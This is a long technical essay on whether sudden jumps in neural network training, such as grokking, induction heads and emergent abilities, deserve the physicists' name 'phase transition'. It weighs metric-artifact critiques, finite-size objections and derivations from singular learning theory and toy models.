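Proponents describe these observations with a term from physics partly because it suggests what to measure, though none of the observations requires it. A physicist who sees a jump looks for an order parameter to tell the two states apart, as Lavie and colleagues do in their theory of attention. Other researchers use a *progress measure*, a number calculated from a network's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the method used by a network that had grokked modular addition, then looked for traces of it in earlier snapshots. The method had been developing steadily while accuracy on unseen examples stayed flat.

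The term "phase transition" also draws attention to sudden changes that the average loss hides. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 5 to 1. The overall loss falls by only 0.0004. If a model gains thousands of abilities at different times, these small drops can add up to a smooth curve. Olsson and colleagues made the same point about arithmetic, which a model could learn with barely any effect on the loss curve. They took the visible bump from induction heads as a sign of an unusually widespread change.

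A more ambitious hope is that very different systems behave alike. Physicists use the word *universality* when different systems, such as some fluids and magnets, follow the same numerical laws near their critical points. Olsson and colleagues used it for the tendency of different networks to develop the same components. They hoped that the induction-head jump could be a "Rosetta stone" connecting those components to the smooth laws that relate a model's loss to its size, much as statistical physics connects particles to temperature and pressure. Thom had also wanted to apply knowledge of one system to another because the two shared a form. Finding the same component in many networks is stronger support for that hope than a resemblance between graphs, but it does not yet establish shared numerical laws like those of fluids and magnets.

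Farid (2026) makes the broadest recent case for borrowing from physics and engineering in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. He complains that AI researchers often rediscover well-understood behaviour under new names, and says that the older fields could help describe, explain and eventually fix it. One of his examples is a language model stuck repeating a phrase. The model gives each possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how often it picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. If the repeated token leads its nearest rival by a gap g, the odds in its favour are e^(g/T) to 1. With a gap of 5, that is about 148 to 1 at T = 1 and 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.5. The same exponential describes a particle escaping from a trough through random kicks.

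The formula follows from how the model picks tokens, so it could be written down without any physics. The comparison with physics was more useful for deciding what to measure next. In tests on the small models GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid found that the trough deepens as the repetition continues and then levels off. He also designed three methods for escaping it, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. He accepts that solving problems this way is "still ahead".

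Farid labels each of his comparisons as proved, measured or conjectured, and calls a sudden spike in the loss a bifurcation only if someone can show that a parameter has crossed a stability threshold. Similar labels would have distinguished Zeeman's model of a buckling beam from his model of a frightened dog. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" much more loosely, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, and say they do not assume the shift is discontinuous. All three of the 2022 observations fit that definition, but so would a change that Steinhardt considered too gradual to call a phase transition.

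## The case that the phrase claims too much

Sceptics make three complaints about claims of phase transitions in AI, and people often treat them as one. The first is that the apparent jump in performance is an artifact of how researchers score a model's answers. The second is that the jump is real but isn't a phase transition. The third is that researchers use the phrase so broadly that it excludes nothing. Each complaint needs different evidence, and a critic can't make all three against the same claim, because no measurement could refute a claim that excludes nothing.

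### How a score can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known argument about scoring. Suppose a model must write a ten-token answer and gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

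| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If each row were a larger model, the middle column would look like an ability that appears late and improves quickly, even though the models had been improving all along. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with 0.5 accuracy per token gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

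Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula can still fit reported scores well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If the loss per token falls as a power of model size, a curve through the first and last of these scores gives 10% at 13 billion parameters, close to the reported 8%, so the leap to 80% doesn't require a break in the trend. But the fit requires the loss on these sums to fall by almost half each time the model doubles in size, and the formula doesn't explain why the trend is so steep.

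Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, the ability to produce the longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them, the models improved steadily with size. With larger tests, they also found that every model, including those that had seemed unable to do the task, got more problems exactly right than chance would predict.

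They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the model rates the right option highest and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score for LaMDA, a Google model whose answers were available, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right one. If that probability rises from 49% to 51%, the model goes from no credit to full credit under the multiple-choice score, but its Brier score only improves from 0.26 to 0.24.

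The 92% figure is the share of claimed abilities that appeared under those two scores, not the share that vanished when somebody changed the score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) treats the other 8% as abilities that remain emergent, but the figure doesn't show that either. How strong this evidence is also depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use the two scores. If 92% of all the tasks did, the figure would be no evidence that the scores made abilities look emergent.

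Schaeffer and colleagues gave a more convincing demonstration with image networks, where they knew of no reported jumps in ability. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The same happened with handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every character in a sequence correctly. This shows that the choice of score can create an apparent jump, but not that it created every jump in language models.

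Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that chance had helped. BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, score and model family that a few would probably look like jumps even if none were real. (They put the number at about a million, although the figures they give multiply to 88,000.)

Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly in public than the paper did, and the evidence supports the paper's version. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some earlier claims of such abilities appear to be mirages.

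The argument is also weaker for multiple-choice tests than for long answers. A threshold makes the score on one question jump, but a benchmark averages many questions. If the questions vary in difficulty, models pass each question's threshold at a different size, and the average rises gradually. A sudden rise in the average therefore suggests something changed for many questions at once. That change may be mundane; for example, Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, largely to models learning to answer in the required format.

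### Jumps that survive a change of score

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right account, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, raising the accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.95 turns a model that usually fails into one that succeeds more often than not. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the best score arguably depends on what people want and that they know of no research on whether human judgement has such thresholds.

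The reply supports the jump's practical importance, but not the claim that the model itself changed abruptly. A student whose marks rise from 49 to 51 may go from failing to passing, but nobody would infer that their mind had been reorganised.

A jump on one score is evidence of an abrupt change in the model only if it also appears on other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the wording of prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for internal measures that move before the visible jump. Removing the examples matters because larger models are better at using them, so an apparently new ability may be a familiar one applied to a new task.

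Some jumps have passed the first of these checks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who plotted models' abilities against their training loss instead of their size. They found that on some tasks the ability appeared only once the loss fell below a certain value, and that continuous scores did not remove this "tipping point". This makes it hard to blame every jump on the score. But a curve that stays flat and then begins to climb steadily also has a tipping point, so the finding is better evidence of a threshold than of a jump.

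*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides clearer evidence. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reset the final layers of each copy to different random values. They trained the copies on a mixture of news text and 10% MMLU questions. Some copies ended near 0% on MMLU because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25% (what guessing would give) or more. The copies also fell into separate groups on MMLU loss, which is a continuous quantity, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). The distribution of their ordinary training loss had one smooth peak, so the split was specific to the task.

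A rigid score can't produce that result. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the probability of success generally changed gradually as models grew. Each model had either learned the skill or not, but no particular size separated the two groups. This undercuts both the claim that continuous scores always show smooth progress and the claim that an ability switches on at a fixed scale.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes a bolder claim, reporting that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. This agreement makes it less likely that one badly chosen score caused the jump, but it doesn't settle whether "phase transition" is the right name for the change.

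### Steep curves and phase transitions

Physicists have a strict reason to object to the name, because a phase transition is exact only in an infinitely large system. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the argument. To find a quantity's average at a given temperature, a physicist adds up one term for each state the system can be in, then divides by a similar sum. Every term varies smoothly with temperature, so if the number of terms is finite, the sums and the average vary smoothly too.

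Taken literally, this objection rules out a phase transition in any network anyone will ever train, but it also rules one out in a kettle of boiling water. A more useful version is about what happens as the system grows. Suppose a network's accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as its share of the training data goes from 35% to 45%. In larger versions of the same system, that ten-point window might shrink to five points, then 2.5, and continue towards zero, as it would at a phase transition. Or it might shrink to nine points, then 8.5, and level off at eight. The two systems look identical at the original size, but the second has a crossover, which stays smooth at every size.

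In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to a single training run and declare a transition, though a steep curve at one size is far from sufficient evidence. They also note that physicists' explanations of grokking contradict one another. Some describe it as a first-order transition, some as a critical point and others as the slow settling of a glass. Explanations of a real event can conflict, and their own tests on modular addition favoured a transition over a simple kind of crossover. But the tests could not determine which type of transition it was, so the name did not yet identify a particular physical theory.

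Krakauer and colleagues add that a physicist usually varies one quantity, such as temperature, whereas "scale" combines a vast body of text and billions of interacting parameters. This objection resembles the one about the two scores in the Gartree prison study. It applies most strongly to comparisons between finished models, which can differ in many ways besides size, and less to small experiments in which researchers vary only the amount of data.

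The jump can be real even if these objections are correct. Zeeman's disk swings across suddenly without a phase transition. A single training run may be more like the disk than like boiling water. If so, physicists would be right to reject the term but not to dismiss the jump.

### When the phrase excludes nothing

Barez and colleagues avoid the strict objection by defining "phase transition" broadly, to cover qualitative shifts whether or not they are sudden. They have a good reason for this, since a network's behaviour and its internal structure need not change at the same time. But almost any learning could count as a qualitative shift, even a child learning to read over three years.

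"Emergent" has stretched in the same way, because Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't require a sharp change. Imagine ten models of increasing size that score 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%. If we choose 60% as the threshold for having the ability, the fifth model lacks it and the sixth has it, which is all the definition requires. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes research on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed the sharp transition associated with emergence. The researchers called the results "gradual emergent abilities".

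Sussmann and Zahler complained that a catastrophe model only restated a discontinuity. When "phase transition" describes a gradual change, there is no discontinuity to restate. Broad definitions of the term are harmless as headings in a survey, but they mislead readers who assume the physicists' meaning. This objection doesn't apply to a specific claim such as that of Olsson and colleagues, who said when a jump would happen and which networks would never show one.

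### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues would fix the vocabulary by dropping suddenness as the test. Emergence, in their account, requires a new description of a system that leaves out most of its details and still predicts what it will do. Fluid dynamics is their model case. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking any of its molecules. No abrupt change is necessary. They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when the term applies:

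- adding components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description
- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one
- the system itself uses compressed representations
- it finds a small set of building blocks from which it can reconstruct its data
- it can reuse what it learned on one task for another

For a language model, this means finding a few internal variables that explain an ability without reference to the individual weights. A sudden rise on a benchmark does not meet the standard, because it is only a change in outward behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues compare such a rise to the jump in a computer program's performance when somebody adds the final loop it needs to work, which shows only that the program is complete.

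They are just as strict about abilities that nobody deliberately trained, such as legal reasoning. A model may have memorised similar cases or found a shortcut, and its training text may already contain most of what the task requires. They also reject *double descent* as an example. In double descent, the error on unseen examples falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, but the same pattern can occur in ordinary linear regression.

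Claims about internal structure have better support. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal Othello moves, appeared to form an internal picture of the board. Krakauer and colleagues call this a possible case of emergence, but they cite later work that described the picture as a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that the network used it to choose moves weak. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In an image network, the peak of double descent coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights, which added evidence from inside the network to a curve that had proved nothing by itself.

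This standard would reorder the evidence for phase transitions, putting the benchmark scores that made emergence famous last. Induction heads seem a strong candidate for emergence, because a simple rule about repeated text predicts both what the model gets right and its mistakes with "Mrs Potter". Grokking on modular addition also looks promising, since Nanda and colleagues found that the network had replaced a memorised table with a method based on trigonometric identities. The speed of the change would not matter in either case.

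The standard is also weak because Krakauer and colleagues set no minimum for how much simpler the new description must be. Any network that succeeds on unseen examples has probably found some regularity that can be described more briefly than by listing its training data. They acknowledge a related difficulty with engineered systems, all of which must ignore irrelevant microscopic details to work. Still, their standard requires researchers to identify the variables that matter, which Thom's theorem did not.

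## Whether the jump is derived from a model

An engineer predicting when a strut will snap starts from its spring and rods and works out which combinations of forces act as a and b. The Gartree researchers instead started from the cusp and looked for prison records to put on its axes. AI researchers have done both. To derive a transition, researchers specify a network, its data and its training rule, then reduce the many weights to a potential in one or two variables. The potential's coefficients are quantities the experimenter already knows, such as the number of training examples. A network with two weights is enough to show the method.

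### A cusp from two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and training should make it return the input unchanged. Its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)²/2. Weight decay of strength β adds β(w₁² + w₂²)/2 and pulls the two weights towards the same size. If both equal w, the total is

E(w) = w⁴/2 − (1 − β)w² + 1/2

Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, this is the cusp formula with a = 0 and b = 1 − β. When β is above 1, the weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. As β falls below 1, they grow continuously as √(1 − β), the kind of onset physicists call second-order. Nobody had to assume a potential or guess at the splitting factor. (As with the rubber-band machine, this is a catastrophe and not strictly a phase transition.)

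With a third weight, the total becomes (1 − w³)²/2 + 3βw²/2, which has a trough at w = 0 for every positive β. When β is below about 0.47, there is also a second trough, where the network has learned its task, and below about 0.40 this second trough is the deeper one. Even then, a network that starts near zero will stay there unless some disturbance carries it over the hump between the two troughs.

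*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same effect of depth in its own model. Two layers give only second-order behaviour, while three can leave a network stuck in the old state after the new one has become preferable. On this account, grokking is delayed until random noise pushes the network out of the old state. The delay can be very sensitive to the settings. In the three-weight example, the hump is about 0.004 high at β = 0.2 and 0.035 high at β = 0.4. With noise of strength 0.005, the standard exponential formula for such escapes makes the delay roughly 450 times longer at β = 0.4. The example shows how a long delay can arise with every control held fixed. It doesn't reproduce grokking, because its network escapes from a state in which it has learned nothing, whereas a grokking network has already memorised its training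 examples.

### The free energy of a solution

Singular learning theory offers a more general derivation. It is Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. This redundancy violates core assumptions of classical statistics, as Lakkapragada (2025) explains in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*.

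The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a probability. After n examples, it multiplies each setting's prior probability by exp(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The result is the *posterior*. It has the same form as the distribution exp(−ΛV) used earlier to explain phase transitions, with n in place of the system's size.

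To compare two kinds of solution, one adds up the posterior weight around each. The *free energy* F is minus the natural logarithm of that total before rescaling, so the solution with the lower free energy is the more probable. For large n, Watanabe proved that

F ≈ nL + λ log n

plus smaller terms. Here L is the loss at the best point in the region, and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures the complexity of the solution. The second term appears because only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best contribute much. If the loss rises as w² in some direction, the useful range of w shrinks as 1/√n, which adds ½ log n to the free energy. A direction in which the loss stays flat adds nothing. A solution that leaves many weights free therefore has a low λ.

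Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the other and a λ higher by 2. It takes over when 0.01n = 2 log n, near n = 1,457.

| Examples (n) | Advantage from lower loss | Cost of higher complexity | Odds on the better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8.0 | 13.4 | 1 to 215 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1 to 45 |
| 1,457 | 14.6 | 14.6 | even |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 120 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 million to 1 |

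The change is fairly gradual, with the better solution's share of the probability rising from 10% to 90% between about 1,200 and 1,710 examples. If both differences were 100 times larger, as they might be in a much bigger network, the solutions would still swap places at 1,457 examples, but the same rise would take only about five examples. The derived transition therefore sharpens as the differences between the solutions grow, and it becomes an exact jump only in the limit where they grow without bound.

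The formula follows the Maxwell rule, except that a wide trough can be favoured over a slightly deeper narrow one. Its result does not depend on which solution was favoured before.

### From a pentagon to a hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network, called the toy model of superposition, stores more features than it has dimensions. In the main version, it compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. Each training example has only one non-zero input, so the network can still work with some overlap between the inputs' representations.

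Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in the good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, and a hexagon represents all six. The control variable is the number of examples, and the behaviour variable is essentially the number of corners.

For these two solutions, λ is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. The network has 18 parameters, two coordinates for each of the six arrows and a bias (an added constant) for each of the six outputs. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions for the hexagon, so its λ is 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss. That removes three more directions, leaving 14, so its λ is 7. The losses are 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon.

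Chen and colleagues also estimated one of the smaller terms in the free energy, which reflects how improbable the prior makes each solution. It adds 2.75 to the cost of the hexagon. The two solutions should then swap places when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. When the researchers drew samples from the actual posterior, using ten data sets at each sample size, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

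This is a success for the theory, because nobody adjusted a number to fit the result. But the closeness of the match shouldn't be given too much weight. Without the extra 2.75, the prediction would be about 445, well outside the observed range, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these smaller terms are poorly understood. Below about 400 examples, they could no longer classify the samples reliably. Watanabe's formula is a theorem about very large n, so experiments have to show whether it works at 600.

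The control can also be the pattern a network has to learn, rather than the amount of data. Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, describes a University of Melbourne master's thesis in which changing this pattern produced both first- and second-order transitions in small networks.

### Deriving transitions in grokking and copying

Other derivations take the physicists' limit more directly. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel studied two tasks on which networks grok. In the first, a "student" network learns a function that depends on its 150 inputs only through their projection onto one hidden direction, the "teacher". The function has a linear part and a weaker cubic part. The behaviour variable is how much a neuron's weights line up with the teacher.

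The theory combines several controls into a single number,

u = n²s/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, σ² the strength of the random noise in training, d the number of inputs, N the number of neurons, and s a scale set by the weight decay on the output weights. Below u ≈ 30.2, the potential has one relevant minimum, at zero alignment. At that value, two others become equally deep, at alignments of roughly 1 and −1. The result becomes exact as the network, its inputs and its data all grow together while u stays fixed.

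The experiment used n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and s = 8/700, which give u = 0.98/σ⁴, so the transition should come at σ² = 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and a sharp change developed near 0.18 as the size increased. The formula also implies that doubling the noise doubles the number of examples needed. The formula's terms come from the network and its training, so it is much closer to the strut example than to the Gartree example with its two scores.

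The first-order transition concerns individual neurons, and the network's output need not jump. Once some neurons have aligned with the teacher, the remaining error is smaller, which reduces the pressure on the others to align. The network passes through a mixed state, which Rubin and colleagues compare to vapour in which droplets are forming. In the numerical solution for their second task, addition modulo a prime number, the mixed state for the prime 401 begins at a noise level of 0.227 and ends at 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% in between. A graph of the error would bend sharply at 0.227 but would not drop vertically.

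The theory also doesn't explain why a network begins to learn a feature long after memorising its training examples, which is the behaviour that gave grokking its name. It replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, and Rubin and colleagues say that this "washes out" the difference between performance on training examples and on unseen ones. They did find a gap between the two in experiments with finite data. The theory describes networks only after they have finished settling, so it doesn't cover a delay during training. It does explain why a network should suddenly begin to learn a feature as the amount of data increases.

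Lavie and colleagues derived a transition for the first half of an induction head, the part that copies information from the previous token. They trained a single attention head to output the previous token at each position in a random sequence. The main control is the number of training sequences, but sequence length and vocabulary size are also controls. One behaviour variable measures how strongly the head averages over the whole sequence, and another measures how strongly it copies from the previous position. The theory takes the network's internal dimension to infinity first, then the sequence length.

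The prediction depends on how the head turns its scores into attention. Ordinary transformers use *softmax*, which makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. With softmax, the potential has two competing minima, and which one is deeper should change at around 300 training sequences. With *linear attention*, which omits the softmax, the head should first begin to average over the sequence through a second-order transition, then shift smoothly towards copying, with the shift centred near 320 sequences. For long sequences, doubling the vocabulary should quadruple the data needed for averaging but increase the data needed for copying by only about 40%.

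Networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, matched both patterns, as did networks sampled from the posterior. This is the strongest of the three derivations because the same method, applied to the same task, predicted a jump for one design and a gradual change for the other. Nobody could have predicted that difference just by calling a steep curve a phase transition. However, the Adam results for linear attention include only runs that reached the deepest minimum, while every softmax run reached it.

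### Whether training time can be a control

All three derivations compare systems that have settled, each with a different amount of data or noise. But most of the jumps that people call phase transitions in AI happen while a single network is training. Critics of Thom had objected that time can't be slowed down to let a system settle, and training raises the same difficulty.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* overlooks this gap. It summarises Rubin and colleagues' theory as one in which the two minima exchange stability as "training time" increases, but the original theory does not include training time. The paper then says that the framework "extends naturally" to its own small language models, and treats statistics about the words they produce as order parameters. No calculation connects those statistics to the weights. The measurements may be sound,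 but the paper applies the theory to them without deriving it from the models, much as the cusp was applied at Gartree.

Training can produce a jump even when the potential doesn't change. Take the two-weight network again, without weight decay, and start both weights at 0.001 with a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each step) of 0.01. The target for the product w₁w₂ is 1. The product takes about 580 steps to reach 0.1, then only about 220 more to reach 0.9. If both weights start at one-millionth, it takes about 1,270 steps to reach 0.1, but the rise to 0.9 still takes about 220. The loss function stays the same, and no trough appears or disappears. The delay occurs because the network starts near a saddle, a level point from which the loss slopes down in some directions, and the slope there is so gentle that the network takes a long time to leave. Chen and colleagues describe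 a literature on "saddle-to-saddle" training, in which networks pass from one saddle to another with lower loss. These jumps follow from a model, but they are neither catastrophes nor phase transitions.

In the toy model of superposition, training can depart far from what the free energy predicts. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, a number at which their formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon. Yet they never saw gradient descent move from a pentagon to a hexagon. A high barrier may separate the two, or the move may be possible but very unlikely at each step. Either way, the runs behaved more like a system obeying the delay rule.

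Chen and colleagues state that there is "no necessary relation" between transitions in the posterior and transitions in training. They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which each jump seen in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior, but the posterior may also have transitions that never occur in training. In their runs, every jump lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ, as expected under the hypothesis. For two kinds of jump, the fuller analysis was inconclusive. The method for estimating λ also gave negative values at some highly degenerate points, though the true λ cannot be negative, but it still ranked the points correctly. The hypothesis is plausible for this network, but nobody has derived it.

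In their softmax experiment, Lavie and colleagues trained a new network for each amount of data. Every run found the deepest minimum, which looks more favourable to the Maxwell rule. But no network started from an earlier solution, so the experiment could not have shown the hysteresis that the delay rule predicts.

The best argument for treating time as a control is that when training uses each example only once, the number of steps determines how much data the network has seen. Rubin and colleagues also note that networks often behave similarly as functions of time and of data. This similarity might explain why a theory about data gives a good qualitative description of a training run. But it doesn't justify using the theory's numbers, because the theory assumes that the network has settled at each amount of data, and a network halfway through a single pass usually hasn't.

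A control can also change over time, even when time is not itself a control. Suppose a network sits in a trough of curvature k and takes steps of size η. Each step multiplies its distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk, so once k exceeds 2/η it overshoots by more each time. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues found the curvature of deep networks rising to about 2/η during training and then oscillating around it, while the loss continued to fall in the long run. The curvature drifts towards a calculable threshold, which meets Farid's condition for calling an event a bifurcation. But crossing the threshold produces oscillation between two points, which Thom's list does not cover. Crossing it also does not guarantee a dramatic failure, since a small transformer that Farid trained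 did not diverge even with several of its curvatures 5% to 14% above the threshold.

The case for treating training time as a control is strongest in networks whose activity settles much faster than their weights change. In a Hopfield network, units adjust to one another until they reach a resting state, and each resting state is a memory. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) shows that such a network can abruptly lose an old memory when learning changes the weights so that its resting state disappears. This is almost exactly Zeeman's picture, with the weights as controls and the activity as behaviour. The paper describes earlier demonstrations of bifurcations in learning networks as non-rigorous and incomplete.

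Farid suggests a similar division for language models, whose weights stay fixed while they generate text and change slowly during training. The main limitation, he points out, is that a pendulum's length is set from outside, whereas training adjusts a model's weights in response to the model's own output.

### Thom's theorem and degenerate minima

Researchers who apply singular learning theory to AI have borrowed directly from catastrophe theory. Chen and colleagues cite Gilmore's 1981 textbook, *Catastrophe Theory for Scientists and Engineers*, for the principle that the points where a potential is level govern how paths across it behave. Others have divided the training of small language models into developmental stages, an idea they trace to Waddington's picture of a cell rolling through branching valleys and to Thom's use of singularities to describe that picture. The talk *Singular Learning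 Theory and AI Safety* compares the present state of AI to the age of high-pressure steam engines, before anyone understood why boilers failed, and lists catastrophe theory, thermodynamics and phase transitions among the sciences that later explained the failures.

These borrowings concern the general picture of forms separated by sudden changes. Thom's classification is harder to apply to neural networks, because they systematically violate its conditions. Without weight decay, the loss (1 − w₁w₂)²/2 is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, for example at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). Thom could set such cases aside as not generic, because almost any small change to the potential destroys them. However, whether a case counts as generic depends on which changes one allows. Weight decay destroys this one, leaving only minima where the two weights are equal. But if the data change so that the right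 output is 1.1 times the input, the minima just move to the curve w₁w₂ = 1.1. The redundancy comes from the network's design, so it survives all the disturbances likely to occur in training.

Watanabe built his theory for these degenerate cases. In one variable, an ordinary trough, where the loss rises as x², has λ = 1/2, while the tip of the cusp, where it rises as x⁴, has λ = 1/4. The coefficient thus measures the same flatness that Thom classified, and it is still defined when the minima form a curve or a surface. But the theory requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. The loss in the toy model of superposition is not analytic at the four-sided solutions, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ numerically there.

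Another option is to remove the degeneracy first. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) does this for a two-layer network, where swapping interchangeable neurons leaves the output unchanged. It adds a penalty on large weights, then reduces the problem to a single equation in one of the standard forms, much as an engineer does for a beam. However, its control parameter gradually turns a linear network into a non-linear one, and nobody varies that parameter during training. The paper also finds that the landscape never reorganises at infinite width, but Rubin and colleagues' transition becomes exact as the width and other quantities grow together. Claims about "large networks" therefore mean little without a stated limit.

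Even a potential that satisfies Thom's conditions can produce changes outside his list. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) points out that where paths lead can also change without any degenerate point being involved. For example, a slight change in the data could redirect the path from a network's starting point into a different minimum, even though all the minima still exist. Two training runs would then end with different solutions, and a search for a vanishing minimum would not explain why.

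When researchers have reduced a network to one or two order parameters, most of these difficulties disappear, along with much of the need for Thom's theorem. Rubin et al. and Lavie et al. have formulas for the whole potential, including the depth of distant minima, which Thom's theorem cannot give because it is local.

### How much reaches language models

As of 2026, nobody appears to have derived a jump in the training of a full language model. The copying head comes closest, but it forms in a one-layer network trained explicitly to copy random tokens. A real induction head needs a second layer and forms while a model learns to predict ordinary text. Lavie and colleagues outline how their method could extend to several layers and call a two-layer network the natural next step.

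They also describe work by Musat and colleagues, who calculated how long a simplified two-layer transformer takes to form an induction head. The head forms in two stages, one with a duration proportional to the sequence length and the other to its square. This result is about training time, so in that respect it is closer to what Olsson and colleagues observed. But as Lavie and colleagues note, such a calculation cannot show whether the change is a phase transition or a crossover, since both could have well-defined timescales.

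Researchers have measured λ and other quantities in language models trained on real text, but they have not derived when those quantities should change. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* says that Watanabe has proved the core theorems, but calls their implications for modern deep learning "still speculative". Lakkapragada's later tests also used only toy settings.

The claim that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger has even less theoretical support. In Rubin and colleagues' formula, the number of neurons, N, is in the denominator, so doubling it while holding everything else fixed halves u. The wider network therefore needs about 41% more examples to reach the transition. This does not contradict Wei and colleagues, because the models they compared differed in training as well as in size. But the best-known derivation for grokking gives no reason to expect a new ability from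 size alone.

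## Whether data could refute a claimed jump

Researchers who can't derive a jump can still test for one if they say what would count against it. Sussmann and Zahler doubted that anyone could do this for the cusp, because some surface will fit any set of points. The statistician Loren Cobb had begun to answer them by 1978. He turned the cusp into a probability model, so a poor fit to the data could count against it. His answer spread slowly. In 1983 Johnson and Lacher still wrote that "practically nothing has been done" on the statistics of elementary catastrophes, although Cobb had taken part in their project.

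### A cusp with noise

In Cobb's version, random kicks constantly disturb the system:

dx = (a + bx − x³)dt + σdW

During a short time dt, the first term moves x down the slope of the potential V, and the second adds a random kick with variance σ²dt. After a long time, the kicks spread the values of x out as fast as the slope draws them together, and the probability density of x is then proportional to exp(−2V/σ²).

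With a = 0, b = 3 and σ² = 2, the troughs lie 2.25 below the hump, so each peak of the density is e^2.25, or about 9.5, times as likely as the midpoint. If a researcher measured many such systems and found most of them near zero, the model would be wrong. (Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2009), in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, print the density without the 2 in the exponent, which would make the ratio 3.1. This doesn't change which cusps their method can fit, because the method also estimates the scale of x.)

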